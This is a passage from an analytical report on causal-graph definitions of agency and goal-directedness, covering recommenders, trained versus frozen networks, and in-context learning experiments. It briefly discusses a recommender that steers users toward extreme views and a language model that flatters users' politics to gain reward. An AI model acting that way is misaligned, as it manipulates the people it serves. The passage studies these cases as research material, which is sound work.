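The two kinds of arrow into a policy show which of its responses are for an end and which are for a means. Consider a commuter who cycles to the office but takes the bus if the council digs up the cycle path. This policy responds to the state of the path. Now suppose the office closes. A commuter who cycled only to get to work no longer cares about the path, so the arrow from the path to the policy disappears under the outcome cut, which makes it non-terminal. A commuter who also enjoys cycling still goes out when the path is good, so the path's arrow is terminal too.

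The same test applies to any number of routes. The commuter's policy may respond to the path, the bus timetable and the price of petrol. If the only purpose of these responses is to get to work, closing the office would end them all. The response to the office itself, such as travelling elsewhere when it moves, does not depend on anything beyond the office. A fixed end with variable means therefore appears in the graph as a terminal edge from the end and non-terminal edges from the mechanisms that lead to it.

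The graph does not show how many alternative routes the system can find, how quickly it finds them, or which value of the end variable it prefers, though these are part of what people mean by pursuing an end. The experimenter has to read them from the policies.

### A recommender that changes its users

Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to a system that recommends content. Critics worry that such systems push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict, which makes it easier to show them things they will click on. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed to remedy this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks the user actually makes.

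The diagram has five variables. $H_1$ is the user's initial opinion, and the system observes $M$, a model of that opinion. $D$ is the content the system recommends. $H_2$ is the user's opinion after seeing the content, and the utility $U$ is the number of clicks predicted from $M$. The recommendation affects $H_2$, but $H_2$ has no effect on $U$, so Everitt and colleagues concluded that the system has no incentive to control how the user's opinion changes.

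Whether this is right depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the recommender can show either a calm article or an angry one. Past users made an average of 5 further clicks after the calm article and 8 after the angry one, because the angry one made them more partisan and they then clicked on whatever supported their side. A predictor trained on these records scores the angry article higher, so the recommender shows it.

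Now suppose readers become harder to sway. The angry article no longer changes their views, and they make only 4 further clicks after reading it. The company retrains the predictor on the new records, the calm article comes out ahead by 5 to 4, and the recommender switches. Nobody changed the articles or the readers' initial opinions. The policy changed because of how readers' opinions respond to what they read, which is the mechanism $\tilde H_2$. The influence runs along the path

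$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D$$

The first arrow is there because $\tilde U$, the rule that turns the model of the user into predicted clicks, was learned from people already influenced by earlier recommendations. Each user's changed opinion still has no effect on the score for that user's own recommendation, so the original diagram is accurate but incomplete. Through the predictor, information about how earlier readers changed affects later decisions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system can be said to influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way, since it adapts to changes in how its recommendations affect them.

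The conclusion would be different if the predictor used a fixed formula to score how well an article's topic matches a user's initial interests. The recommendations might still make users angrier, but if users became harder to sway, the formula would give the same scores and the recommender would show the same articles. The influence on users' opinions would then be a side effect.

Both versions have the same influence diagram; only their mechanised graphs differ. Kenton and colleagues conclude more generally that an analysis of incentives from the diagram alone is trustworthy only if no mechanism except a policy responds to other mechanisms. The path also matters when testing a real recommender. If the tester brings in readers who are harder to sway but does not let the company retrain the predictor, the recommendations will stay the same, and the influence will wrongly look like a side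 effect.

The response passes through the predicted clicks, which remain the only utility in the diagram, so it is not evidence that changing opinions is the system's end. Changing opinions is at most a means to a higher score.

### Systems that converge on a target

Alex Flint's account of optimisation, published in 2020, is closer to von Bertalanffy's equifinality. Kenton and colleagues quote his definition of an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The system must do so from a larger set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, and despite disturbances along the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program will still arrive at the right answer.

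A ball in a valley also qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. If someone builds a barrier halfway down, the ball stops there, but a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. A barrier that stays in place is a change of mechanism, so this account can measure lasting success, which the adaptation definition leaves out. It does not distinguish between a robot that adopted a new policy and one whose existing policy already covered barriers.

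Many people would hesitate to say that the ball has a goal. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, also explains goals in terms of convergence, but requires the target to be far from equilibrium, so that the system has to use energy to stay there. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) points out that this condition excludes not only the ball but also Lenia, a computer simulation with no explicit energy variable whose moving patterns meet many of the traditional criteria for goal-directedness. The paper leaves open whether the shape of a basin of attraction could be enough to measure goal-directedness without an energy requirement.

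Another difficulty is explaining where the target comes from. An observer can call the bottom of the valley a target, but nothing goes wrong for the ball if it ends up elsewhere. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that living things differ because they must maintain the conditions of their own existence, and whether they survive determines what counts as success. This gives an organism its own standard, but this account would not help much with a robot whose task is unrelated to its survival.

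Kenton and colleagues also object that Flint's definition does not say which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. Flint left this out partly on purpose. A growing tree moves towards its mature form, but no separate part of it optimises the rest. For systems that do contain an agent, Flint suggests looking at how easily someone can redirect them. Changing a few memory cells might make the robot move its ball to a different place, while moving the bottom of a valley takes a lot of digging.

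Kenton and colleagues doubt that this would identify decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable changes where the system is likely to end up, just as tilting the valley floor would redirect the ball. Terminal edges give a more definite answer because they lead to the particular variable whose policy responds for the sake of the outcome. But someone must first list the robot's movements as a variable, whereas Flint's account can start from the whole physical system.

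### The future influencing the past

An arrow from the rule for an outcome to the policy behind an earlier action seems to run backwards in time. Scott Garrabrant's *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines an agent as a mechanism through which the future can affect the past. An agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action. Kenton and colleagues say their own definition closely matches this one, and they cite the arrows $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ in the mouse's graph as evidence.

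A system is not an agent just because its present behaviour can be described in terms of its future state. The formula for the tank includes the final amount $E/k$, so one could say that the tank is "aiming" at it. Von Bertalanffy explains that such formulas only restate ordinary causes, since the rate of change depends on the current amount in the tank. He reserves true purposiveness for cases where foresight of the goal directs behaviour, and he blames much confusion in biology on failing to distinguish purposiveness from equifinality.

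Garrabrant's explanation relies on foresight of this kind. The agent forms an abstract model of the consequences, then chooses, and then the consequences occur, so no cause comes after its effect. The explanation of Kenton and colleagues relies on repetition instead, and a bandit algorithm can learn from repetition just by keeping a running average of the reward from each option. It is debatable whether a list of averages counts as a model of the future, but the adaptation definition does not depend on the answer. Garrabrant's explanation better fits the commuter who changes route after a single announcement.

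Garrabrant did not think existing causal models could express this picture properly. The model in the agent's head is a coarse version of what will happen in detail. In a standard causal graph, a coarse variable is a function of the detailed ones, as an average is a function of the numbers it summarizes, so the arrow runs from the detail to the summary. Garrabrant needs the summary to come first. One could draw the arrow the other way, but then someone could add a second copy of the summary after the detail, and the mathematics would not determine which copy belongs before the choice. The essay introduced Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets, a new framework for reasoning about time.

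Mechanism variables avoid some of this difficulty, because the slipperiness of the ice is an ongoing condition rather than a summary of one future slip. They also don't specify where a model of the consequences has to be. For a thermostat, perhaps only the designer has such a model.

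## Whether the training process or the trained network is the agent

An installed thermostat keeps switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone has rewired the heater to cool. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

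They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends. The argument has six steps:

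1. A system is an agent only if its policy would change when its actions came to affect the world differently, provided it had the chance to find out.
2. A trained network's policy is the function that its weights compute.
3. Once developers freeze the weights, no change in the environment can alter that function.
4. The trained network is therefore not an agent.
5. If the environment had been different during training, training would have produced different weights and so a different policy.
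6. The training process, together with the network it produces, is therefore an agent.

Kenton and colleagues limit their conclusion to "most" reinforcement-learning agents and say only that the learned policy "in general" fails the test. Step 3 is a fact about how people deploy networks. Step 2 is much easier to dispute, because networks with a memory can change their behaviour a great deal while their weights stay the same.

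The two halves of the argument use the same test and differ only in when the environment changes. An experimenter can test the thermostat alone by rewiring the heater after installation, or test the thermostat together with its designers by telling them about the rewiring before they start work and looking at what they build. Similarly, the experimenter can change a network's environment after training, or change it beforehand and train again.

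Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Roman Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a thermostat combined with its own design history is a strange sort of object. He also found "learned policy" ambiguous, since it could mean either an abstract description of behaviour or the device that stores the description. Neither seemed to him a natural candidate for an agent, so he preferred to ask about the physical machine that acts on the policy.

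### Reflexes, ants and "proper agents"

Living things raise the same problem. In the online discussion of the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle must be for that representation to count.

Tom Everitt replied that evolution in another kind of world would have given people other reflexes. He therefore attributed the decision behind a spinal reflex to evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer about the ant. He distinguished these cases from what he called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from evolution, design or training. He thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because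 people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

Everitt described his thoughts on this as half-developed and gave no formal definition. The example of humans does suggest a test, which a person passes and a thermostat fails. After the process that made the system has finished, we change the environment and see whether the system adapts without anyone running that process again.

Without a restriction like this, inherited agency is very widespread. An animal's fur would have been a different thickness in a warmer climate, and its thickness would not have depended on the climate if fur had no effect on body heat. Fur thickness is therefore a decision under the terminal-edge test, with evolution as part of the agent. This is coherent, but it means that we can find an agent in a system's history and still know little about whether the finished system can pursue anything by itself.

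The 2023 forum sequence *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* treats adaptation as a matter of degree. In its third post, MacDermott and colleagues borrow a classification from Dennett, in which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues classify language models as Gregorian because they learn many things from humans during training and people can teach them more in a prompt.

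They also suggest ways to measure adaptation:

- its speed, by making mechanism interventions on different timescales, such as an evolutionary and a human one;
- its effectiveness, by comparing performance with and without the intervention, for example by the worst-case regret;
- its robustness, by counting which changes to the environment the system handles appropriately;
- its retargetability, by counting which changes to the utility it handles.

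On this scheme, a thermostat has a little agency, a fish has more and a human more still. The post lists reinforcement-learning policies among its examples of agents, which the 2022 paper generally did not. However, the post presents the timescales as a possible extension of the framework and does not carry it out.

### Adaptation without any learning time

The original framework doesn't represent how quickly agents adapt. One reader of the paper objected that it contains no learning dynamics. In the model, every agent switches to a best response as soon as someone changes a mechanism.

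This follows from measuring a policy only once learning has finished. The mechanised graph then compares the policies a system settles on under different sets of rules. A system that adapts after one mistake has the same graph as one that needs a million attempts, as long as both eventually settle on the same policies.

The definition leaves the modeller to decide how long to wait for a system to adapt and which processes may run in the meantime. For some purposes this is an advantage, because the definition can then apply to both evolution and people. But it also means that a network with no memory changes its policy if developers may retrain it during the wait, and never does otherwise. It is also unclear whether the definition counts a learner that never settles on a policy as an agent, such as an investor in a market whose rules change faster than anyone can learn them.

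### Two slot machines and a frozen network

The reader who raised this objection also gave three examples that challenge step 2. In the first, a program has learned to go left in a three-square world because the cheese was always on the left. If someone moves the cheese, the program still goes left, so it seems not to be an agent. In the second, the program can see the cheese and goes to wherever it is. In the third, a language model with fixed weights acts in a simulated world. When someone lowers the force of gravity, the model notices, works out what has changed and moves differently. The reader thought the second and third programs were agents, even though nobody had retrained either of them.

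Like the mouse with an unalterable habit, the second program corrects but does not adapt. The third can notice when its actions have new effects. A much simpler system illustrates this.

Suppose a frozen network plays two slot machines, A and B. A pays out 80% of the time and B 20%. The network remembers which machine it played last and whether that machine paid, and its weights implement the following table:

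| Last machine | Did it pay? | Next machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A |
| A | No | B |
| B | Yes | B |
| B | No | A |

The network stays with a machine that has just paid and switches away from one that has not, so it plays A next if A has just paid or B has just failed. The chance that it plays A next is 0.8 whichever machine it has just played, so it plays A 80% of the time. Its average payoff is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ per round.

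Suppose someone swaps the payoffs without announcing it. On the next round the network still plays A with probability 0.8, because its memory holds only a result from before the swap, and its expected payoff falls to 0.32. After that round, the probability that it plays A drops to 0.2, and its average payoff returns to 0.68. If the network had learned to always play A, its average payoff would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 and stayed there. The network's weights and every row of the table stay the same throughout.

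Whether the network's policy has changed depends on what we mean by its policy. We can make the two possibilities precise using Kenton and colleagues' repeated-game construction, in which $X$ is the machine played and $U$ is the payoff.

If the policy is the whole map from history to action, then the mechanism $\tilde X^2$ for the second round is the table. The network observes the previous choice and payoff, so they affect its next choice through ordinary arrows between events, $X^1 \to X^2$ and $U^1 \to X^2$. Nothing affects the table itself, so there is no arrow into $\tilde X^2$ and the network is not an agent.

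If the policy is the current rule, then $\tilde X^2$ is the probability of playing each machine in round 2 in the light of what has happened so far. This probability depends on the earlier payoff. Dropping the events of round 1 and merging the two copies of each mechanism, as Kenton and colleagues do, gives

$$\tilde U^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde X^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde U \to \tilde X$$

Swapping the payoffs moves $\tilde X$ from an 80% preference for A to an 80% preference for B. The payoff has no children left in the graph, so the arrow survives the outcome cut and is also terminal. To apply the action cut, we make both machines pay equally often. If the network picks its first machine at random, it then plays each machine half the time in the long run, whether both pay 90% of the time or 10%. Its choice of machine is therefore a decision and the payoff is a utility, even though the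 network's entire policy fits into a table with four rows.

There are good reasons to prefer the current rule. Kenton and colleagues built the construction for a bandit algorithm. When the payoffs change, an ordinary bandit program updates stored numbers, such as the average reward from each machine. Its code stays the same but produces different choices. If that counts as a change of policy, the same change should arguably count when a frozen network stores the numbers in its memory.

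The whole-map reading, if applied consistently, also undermines step 6. A training algorithm is itself a fixed map from the experience collected in training to a set of weights. One could even describe a person as a fixed, very complicated map from everything that has happened to them to what they do next. If policies are whole maps, then none of these systems adapts, and the training process is no more an agent than the network is. A defender of the original verdict could reply that weights last, while a network's memory is often wiped between tasks. This is true, but it is a difference in how long the adaptation lasts, so it fits better with a scale of speeds and durations than with a yes-or-no verdict.

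The current-rule reading might count too many systems as agents. The habitual mouse's current rule also changes, in a sense, when it sees the cheese on the other side. The action cut excludes this mouse because it would follow the cheese even if its steps took it nowhere. The thermostat is excluded for a simpler reason: its falling temperature readings are evidence that the heater now cools, but it doesn't use them as evidence. The current-rule reading therefore counts frozen networks as agents if their memory contains information about what their actions lead to, but not if they only react to their current input.

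### Networks trained to learn

Such networks have existed since at least 2016, when *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) trained a small recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next. At each step the network received its last action, the reward for that action and the trial number. It played 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each, choosing between two slot machines. Their payoff probabilities were redrawn for every episode, so no fixed preference for one machine could have worked.

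Wang and colleagues then stopped changing the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes, clearing its internal activity before each one. The network lost less reward from playing the worse machine than did Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), two standard algorithms for the problem, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well a typical network performs.

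When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else, its performance fell to chance on every bandit task. This is good evidence that its choices depended on the payoffs it received. Because its weights never changed, the network had to find the better machine again in each episode.

Wang and colleagues use both senses of "policy" in one paragraph. They write that the agent's policy is fixed after training because the weights are frozen, and then that the agent can adapt its strategy to a new environment because the policy depends on history. *RL²* (2016) describes the same kind of system as two learning algorithms. A slow, general-purpose algorithm sets the weights of a recurrent network. Those weights encode a fast algorithm, and the network's activations store what the fast algorithm has learned about the current problem. In these terms, Kenton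 and colleagues reached their verdict by applying the adaptation test to the slow algorithm and not to the fast one.

### Language models that adapt in context

Language models can also change their behaviour in response to the text in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. A model often does better at a new task when its prompt includes a few examples or a record of its own earlier attempts.

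There is a mathematical reason to doubt that weights and context are fundamentally different. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. *Learning without training* (2025) derives, for a simplified block, a change to the weights that would affect the block's output in the same way as a given piece of context. Each new word in the context then corresponds to another small update of the weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to more realistic blocks, and checks it on simple regression tasks. So a fixed network reading a longer text can also be described as a network whose weights change as it reads a shorter one.

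However, the equivalence holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. It makes the current-rule reading more natural for transformers, but it does not show that a model's behaviour changes in a useful direction. To show that, we need to change the rules in experiments and observe how the model responds.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, ran a task much like the two slot machines. On each trial, a person or a model saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answered left or right. A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. From time to time, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning. After a reversal, someone who learns each word separately has to make four mistakes, one for each word, while someone who realises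 that the whole rule has flipped needs only one mistake to answer correctly for the words that have not yet come up again.

In the sessions where Zeng and Wang found this kind of inference, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after a reversal, then rose on the next trial to about 80% for language models and over 90% for humans. These figures overstate typical performance because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions for that recovery. Only 16.2% of sessions with the open models they later retrained qualified. Across all of those models' sessions, accuracy just after the first mistake was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the open models were small and are now old, and the share of qualifying sessions rose steadily with model size. Further training of the same models on other sequences of the same kind raised that share to 76.1% and the accuracy to 77%.

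Other results vary just as widely. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave Centaur, a language model meant to stand in for human participants in experiments, two slot machines whose payoffs reversed at trial 50. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the machine that no longer paid, and in some runs it didn't shift at all, although its training data included a similar task. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting test in which the matching rule changes without notice, and found that language models typically adjusted to feedback faster than people did.

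More recent work tests agents on practical tasks. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, gave seven language models jobs to do by typing commands into a computer. For each job they made a second version in which something that a successful solution had relied on was no longer true. For example, a folder where the solution saved its results might now refuse new files. The instructions and the criterion for success stayed the same, and the job was still possible. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded on one of the three sets of jobs, for four of the models and for the average of all seven:

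| Model | Original environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| Average of all seven | 84.1 | 53.4 |

Since the old solution no longer worked, most of the successes in the right-hand column required the model to find another way to reach the same goal. All seven models sometimes did this. The comparison between models is less certain, because Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to create the changed jobs and kept only those it could sometimes solve.

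Singh and colleagues also tried telling the models what had changed, without suggesting what to do about it. On average, this recovered 71.7% of the lost performance. Much of the failure therefore came from not working out what had changed. The adaptation test is meant to allow for this by making sure the system can find out. Noticing that something was wrong was often not enough. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in roughly 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

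Some changes may be harder to adapt to than others. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) has agents track an environment whose rules drift. In 17.7% of episodes, the agents noticed that new factors had replaced old ones but missed that a familiar factor now had the opposite effect, as if a heater had started to cool the room. In 4.1%, they noticed the opposite effect but missed the replacement.

### Does the reward drive the change?

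A terminal edge requires behaviour to respond to some outcome for that outcome's sake, not just to change after experience. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models pass something like this test. They gave a model a task, gave its answer a numerical score, and then asked again with all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The answers improved as the record grew, and they concluded that the model was doing reinforcement learning within its context.

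Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether scores on past attempts help language models improve. Using programming problems and a text-based science game, they kept the record of past attempts but inverted the scores, so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, assigned them at random, or left them out. A system that learned from the scores should have got worse when they were inverted, but the models improved almost as much as they did with true scores. Random scores also made no clear difference.

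To rule out effects of the models' own accumulating attempts, Kwon and colleagues then showed six models the same five attempts at each problem and varied only the scores. The model's improvement depended on true scores in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with false scores, and in 213 it did not improve. A separate analysis suggested that one model was largely copying. Showing it ten earlier programs raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%, and the increase was larger for the worst program than for the best.

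In terms of mechanised graphs, Kwon and colleagues intervened on the rule that produces the score, and the policy barely changed. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network lost all its skill without the reward, so the two systems differ sharply on this test even though both adapt with frozen weights. The language models may still have had the goal of writing correct programs, which the task description asked for, and ignored a score that added little. The result also covers only raw records of past attempts and small to mid-sized models. Agents that write themselves notes about what went wrong might use the scores better.

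### Whose goals the test detects

If the training process is the agent, the utility that the test detects is whatever training rewards. For Wang and colleagues' network, this is the payoff from the slot machines, and for the thermostat, it is the room temperature its designers wanted. Identifying this utility helps show what a training set-up selects for, including side effects nobody intended. It is less useful for predicting what the trained network will do in new situations, because a network can learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

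If the frozen network is the agent, the test detects the outcomes for which the network itself adjusts its behaviour after training. MacDermott and colleagues suggest identifying a system's goal by the mechanism interventions it adapts to. In their example, a language model changes its answers to match the user's political leanings, and its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to find a case where flattery no longer earns reward and see whether the model keeps flattering the user or does what earns reward.

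When the test is applied to language models, much of the goal-directed behavior it finds may come from the user's instructions. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the models worked around obstacles to finish a task that a user had typed in, and they would have worked towards something else if given a different instruction. An experiment that keeps the instruction fixed cannot separate pursuit of the user's task from pursuit of goals the model would have under any prompt.

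The training process and the network can both be agents, on different timescales and with different goals. Singh and colleagues' experiments show how the two are connected. Ordinary reinforcement learning on terminal jobs raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% in the original environments but only from 7.1% to 11.1% in the changed ones. When they replaced half of the training jobs with changed versions of the same jobs, success in the changed environments rose to 27.6%, while success in the original ones stayed almost the same. The network's ability to adapt without retraining therefore came from what its training rewarded, much as people's ability to adapt without evolving further came from evolution.

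The division is also becoming harder to draw in practice, because a deployed agent may keep learning in both ways. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways for one language model to learn from its own attempts at 109 tasks. Some kept the experience in the prompt, some updated the weights and some did both. To find out which part of such a system adapted to a change in its environment, an experimenter has to repeat the test with the weights frozen, and again with the memory cleared.

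## Systems the adaptation definition classifies wrongly

Whether a thermostat or a frozen network adapts depends on whether we count the process that made it as part of the system. Other systems are hard to classify even after we settle that. Some seem to adapt although nobody would call them agents, while some obvious agents show no sign of adapting. Examples without a named source are our own illustrations.

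### Electric current

When electric current reaches a fork, it divides in the way that wastes the least power as heat. Vadlamani, Xiao and Yablonovitch (2020) describe this as a kind of optimisation in *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization*. Doyle and Snell prove in *Random Walks and Electric Networks* that current minimises this waste in any network of resistors. The physics is standard, but its use as a counterexample to the adaptation definition is this report's own.

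Suppose 4 amperes reach a fork between a resistor of $R_1 = 1$ ohm and one of $R_2 = 3$ ohms. If $i$ amperes take the first branch, the total heat in watts is

$$H = R_1 i^2 + R_2 (4 - i)^2$$

which is lowest when $R_1 i = R_2(4 - i)$. This gives 3 amperes in the first branch and 1 in the second. If someone swaps the 1-ohm resistor for one of 9 ohms, the current divides the other way, with 1 ampere in the first branch and 3 in the second.

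| Amperes in the two branches | Heat with 1 and 3 ohms | Heat with 9 and 3 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 12 watts | 84 watts |
| 2 and 2 | 16 watts | 48 watts |
| 1 and 3 | 28 watts | 36 watts |

Unlike the rock in the pipe, the current therefore seems to adapt. Its old division would now be wasteful, and it has changed to the best new one.

The terminal-edge tests do not obviously exclude this system. Let the division of the current be the candidate decision $D$ and the heat be the candidate utility $H$. The resistances fix how heat depends on the division, so they are the mechanism $\tilde H$. Changing them changes the division, which gives an arrow $\tilde H \to \tilde D$. The arrow passes the outcome cut because $H$ has no children. The action cut requires settings in which the heat does not depend on the division. If the experimenter can adjust only the resistances, the only such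 setting has both at zero. With nothing left to vary, the arrow cannot fail this test, so the procedure labels the current's division a decision made to keep heat down.

The best reply is that resistance acts on the current directly. *Optimising Principle for Non-Equilibrium Phase Transitions and Pattern Formation* (2012) notes that the current that minimises heat is the one Ohm's law gives. The condition $R_1 i = R_2(4-i)$ means that the voltage is the same across both branches, and the current would satisfy it whether or not resistors gave off heat. Swapping a resistor changes both where the current goes and how much heat it produces there. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to make sure they can measure and set every variable, including every mechanism. Here, the experimenter cannot set $\tilde H$ without also affecting the current. A better model treats resistance as an ordinary variable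 with arrows to both the current and the heat. Ohm's law is then the current's mechanism and stays the same whichever resistor is in place, so the model has no arrows between mechanisms and therefore no agent.

An experiment can check this reply, so we can't use it to dismiss just any inconvenient case. The circuit goes in a box with a heater that brings the total heat to 200 watts however the current divides. If someone then swaps the resistor, the current still redistributes, even though this can no longer change how much heat leaves the box. The response survives the action cut, so the arrow is not terminal.

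A similar check distinguishes minimising heat production from minimising entropy production. Vadlamani and colleagues treat the two as the same principle, but the 2012 paper shows that they differ when the resistors are at different temperatures. Each resistor produces entropy at a rate equal to its rate of heat production divided by its absolute temperature. Suppose the 1-ohm resistor is at 300 kelvin and the 3-ohm resistor at 900, with their resistances unchanged. A system that minimised entropy production would then divide the current evenly, but the current still divides 3 to 1, as Ohm's law requires.

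The current is a counterexample to the one-sentence definition if we count as adaptation any change that follows a change in an action's effects. The terminal-edge version avoids this problem, provided the experimenter can change those effects separately.

### Adapting for the worse

Suppose a market stall sells $a - p$ umbrellas an hour at a price of $p$ pounds, where $a$ depends on the weather. The hourly takings are $p(a-p)$, so the price that maximizes them is $a/2$. The seller believes that prices should be low on busy days and high on quiet days, and charges $10 - a/2$.

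| $a$ | Price charged | Takings | Takings at the old price of £5 | Best possible takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £5 | £25 | £25 | £25 |
| 12 | £4 | £32 | £35 | £36 |
| 8 | £6 | £12 | £15 | £16 |

Every time the weather changes, the seller changes the price and earns less than if the price had stayed the same. If the market's organisers agreed to buy a fixed number of umbrellas for a fixed sum, the seller would stop adjusting the price. The arrow from takings to pricing is therefore terminal, and the seller counts as an agent.

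That seems right, because the seller adjusts the price to increase the takings and is just mistaken about how to do it. A definition that required success would exclude anyone with false beliefs about their situation. MacDermott and colleagues don't require success in their measure, MEG, either. A policy that reliably gets the worst result scores as high as one that reliably gets the best, because neither result is likely to be an accident. They mention that such a policy could get a negative score instead.

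The definition is harder to defend against a clockwork mouse. The mouse is on the ice from the earlier example, with probability $p$ of ending up on the side it chose and probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right. Its sensors measure both probabilities. It goes right if the second decimal digit of $q$ is even and left if it is odd, except that it always goes right when $p$ is 0.5. Suppose $p$ is 0.75. When $q$ is 0.90, the mouse goes right and has a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. When $q$ is 0.91, it goes left and its chance is about 0.30. When $q$ is 0.10, it goes right and its chance is 0.30.

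This mouse passes every test that an ordinary mouse passes. Its policy responds to $q$, and the response stops when its movements have no effect. Its response to the ice disappears when $q$ is 0.5, so that arrow is not terminal. It has the same mechanised graph as a mouse that wants cheese, but it neither seeks nor avoids cheese.

Choosing better variables would not solve this problem, because the experimenter can already set $p$ and $q$ separately. The main theorem excludes the clockwork mouse only by assuming that every agent plays a best response. The definition therefore needs to require some success, measured by a utility function that does not rate all outcomes equally. This requirement could be lenient, because the umbrella seller still earns at least three quarters of the best possible takings in the table, while the clockwork mouse often does worse than chance.

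### Agents that never need to change

A collector who values a painting at £1,000 enters a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding £1,000 is best whatever the others do. A higher bid could change the result only by making the collector pay more than £1,000, and a lower bid only by losing the painting when the collector could have bought it for less than £1,000. An experimenter can add richer rivals or remove some, and the collector will still bid £1,000, so by this test the collector looks like a non-agent, as the rock does.

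Richer interventions would show that the collector is an agent. If the auctioneer announces that winners will now pay their own bids, the collector will bid less than £1,000. More generally, if a choice can affect the agent's utility, some change in the rules will make the old choice a bad one, for example by swapping its consequences with those of an alternative. One of the theorem's five assumptions guarantees that the experimenter can make such changes. In practice, many of these changes may be impossible or too expensive, and we can conclude little from a policy that stays the same under only a few.

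The adaptation test more easily handles some cases that cause trouble for measures based on actual behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so nobody can distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Under the adaptation test, an experimenter can put cheese in the grid and see whether the mouse starts heading for it.

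### Agents that never hear of the change

A lighthouse keeper lights the lamp every night to guide ships, unaware that they now use a different route. The keeper behaves the same way as an automatic lamp. As with the firm that had no sales figures yet, a fair test has to let the keeper find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues note that this is easy with people, because we can tell them. A letter about the new route would be enough to show the difference between the keeper and the lamp.

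The test has to allow only messages that the system can use as it is. Otherwise, an engineer could "inform" the automatic lamp by fitting a radio receiver and a switch that turns it off when no ships are due. The lamp would then respond to the change, but only because the engineer had built a new system. The keeper needs no such changes, because the keeper could already read and see why an unused route needs no light.

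### A device that prevents adaptation

Suppose a mouse that learns normally wears a collar that will sedate the learning part of its brain as soon as anyone changes the ice or the cheese. The mouse would then keep its old habits instead of adapting, so it isn't an agent by the one-sentence definition. Its twin without a collar is an agent by that definition, even though the collar has not done anything yet.

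Philosophers know this problem from discussions of dispositions such as fragility. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is ready to cast a spell that will make a fragile glass unbreakable if anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it must be as fragile as every other glass from the same production line, because it is exactly like them. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested.

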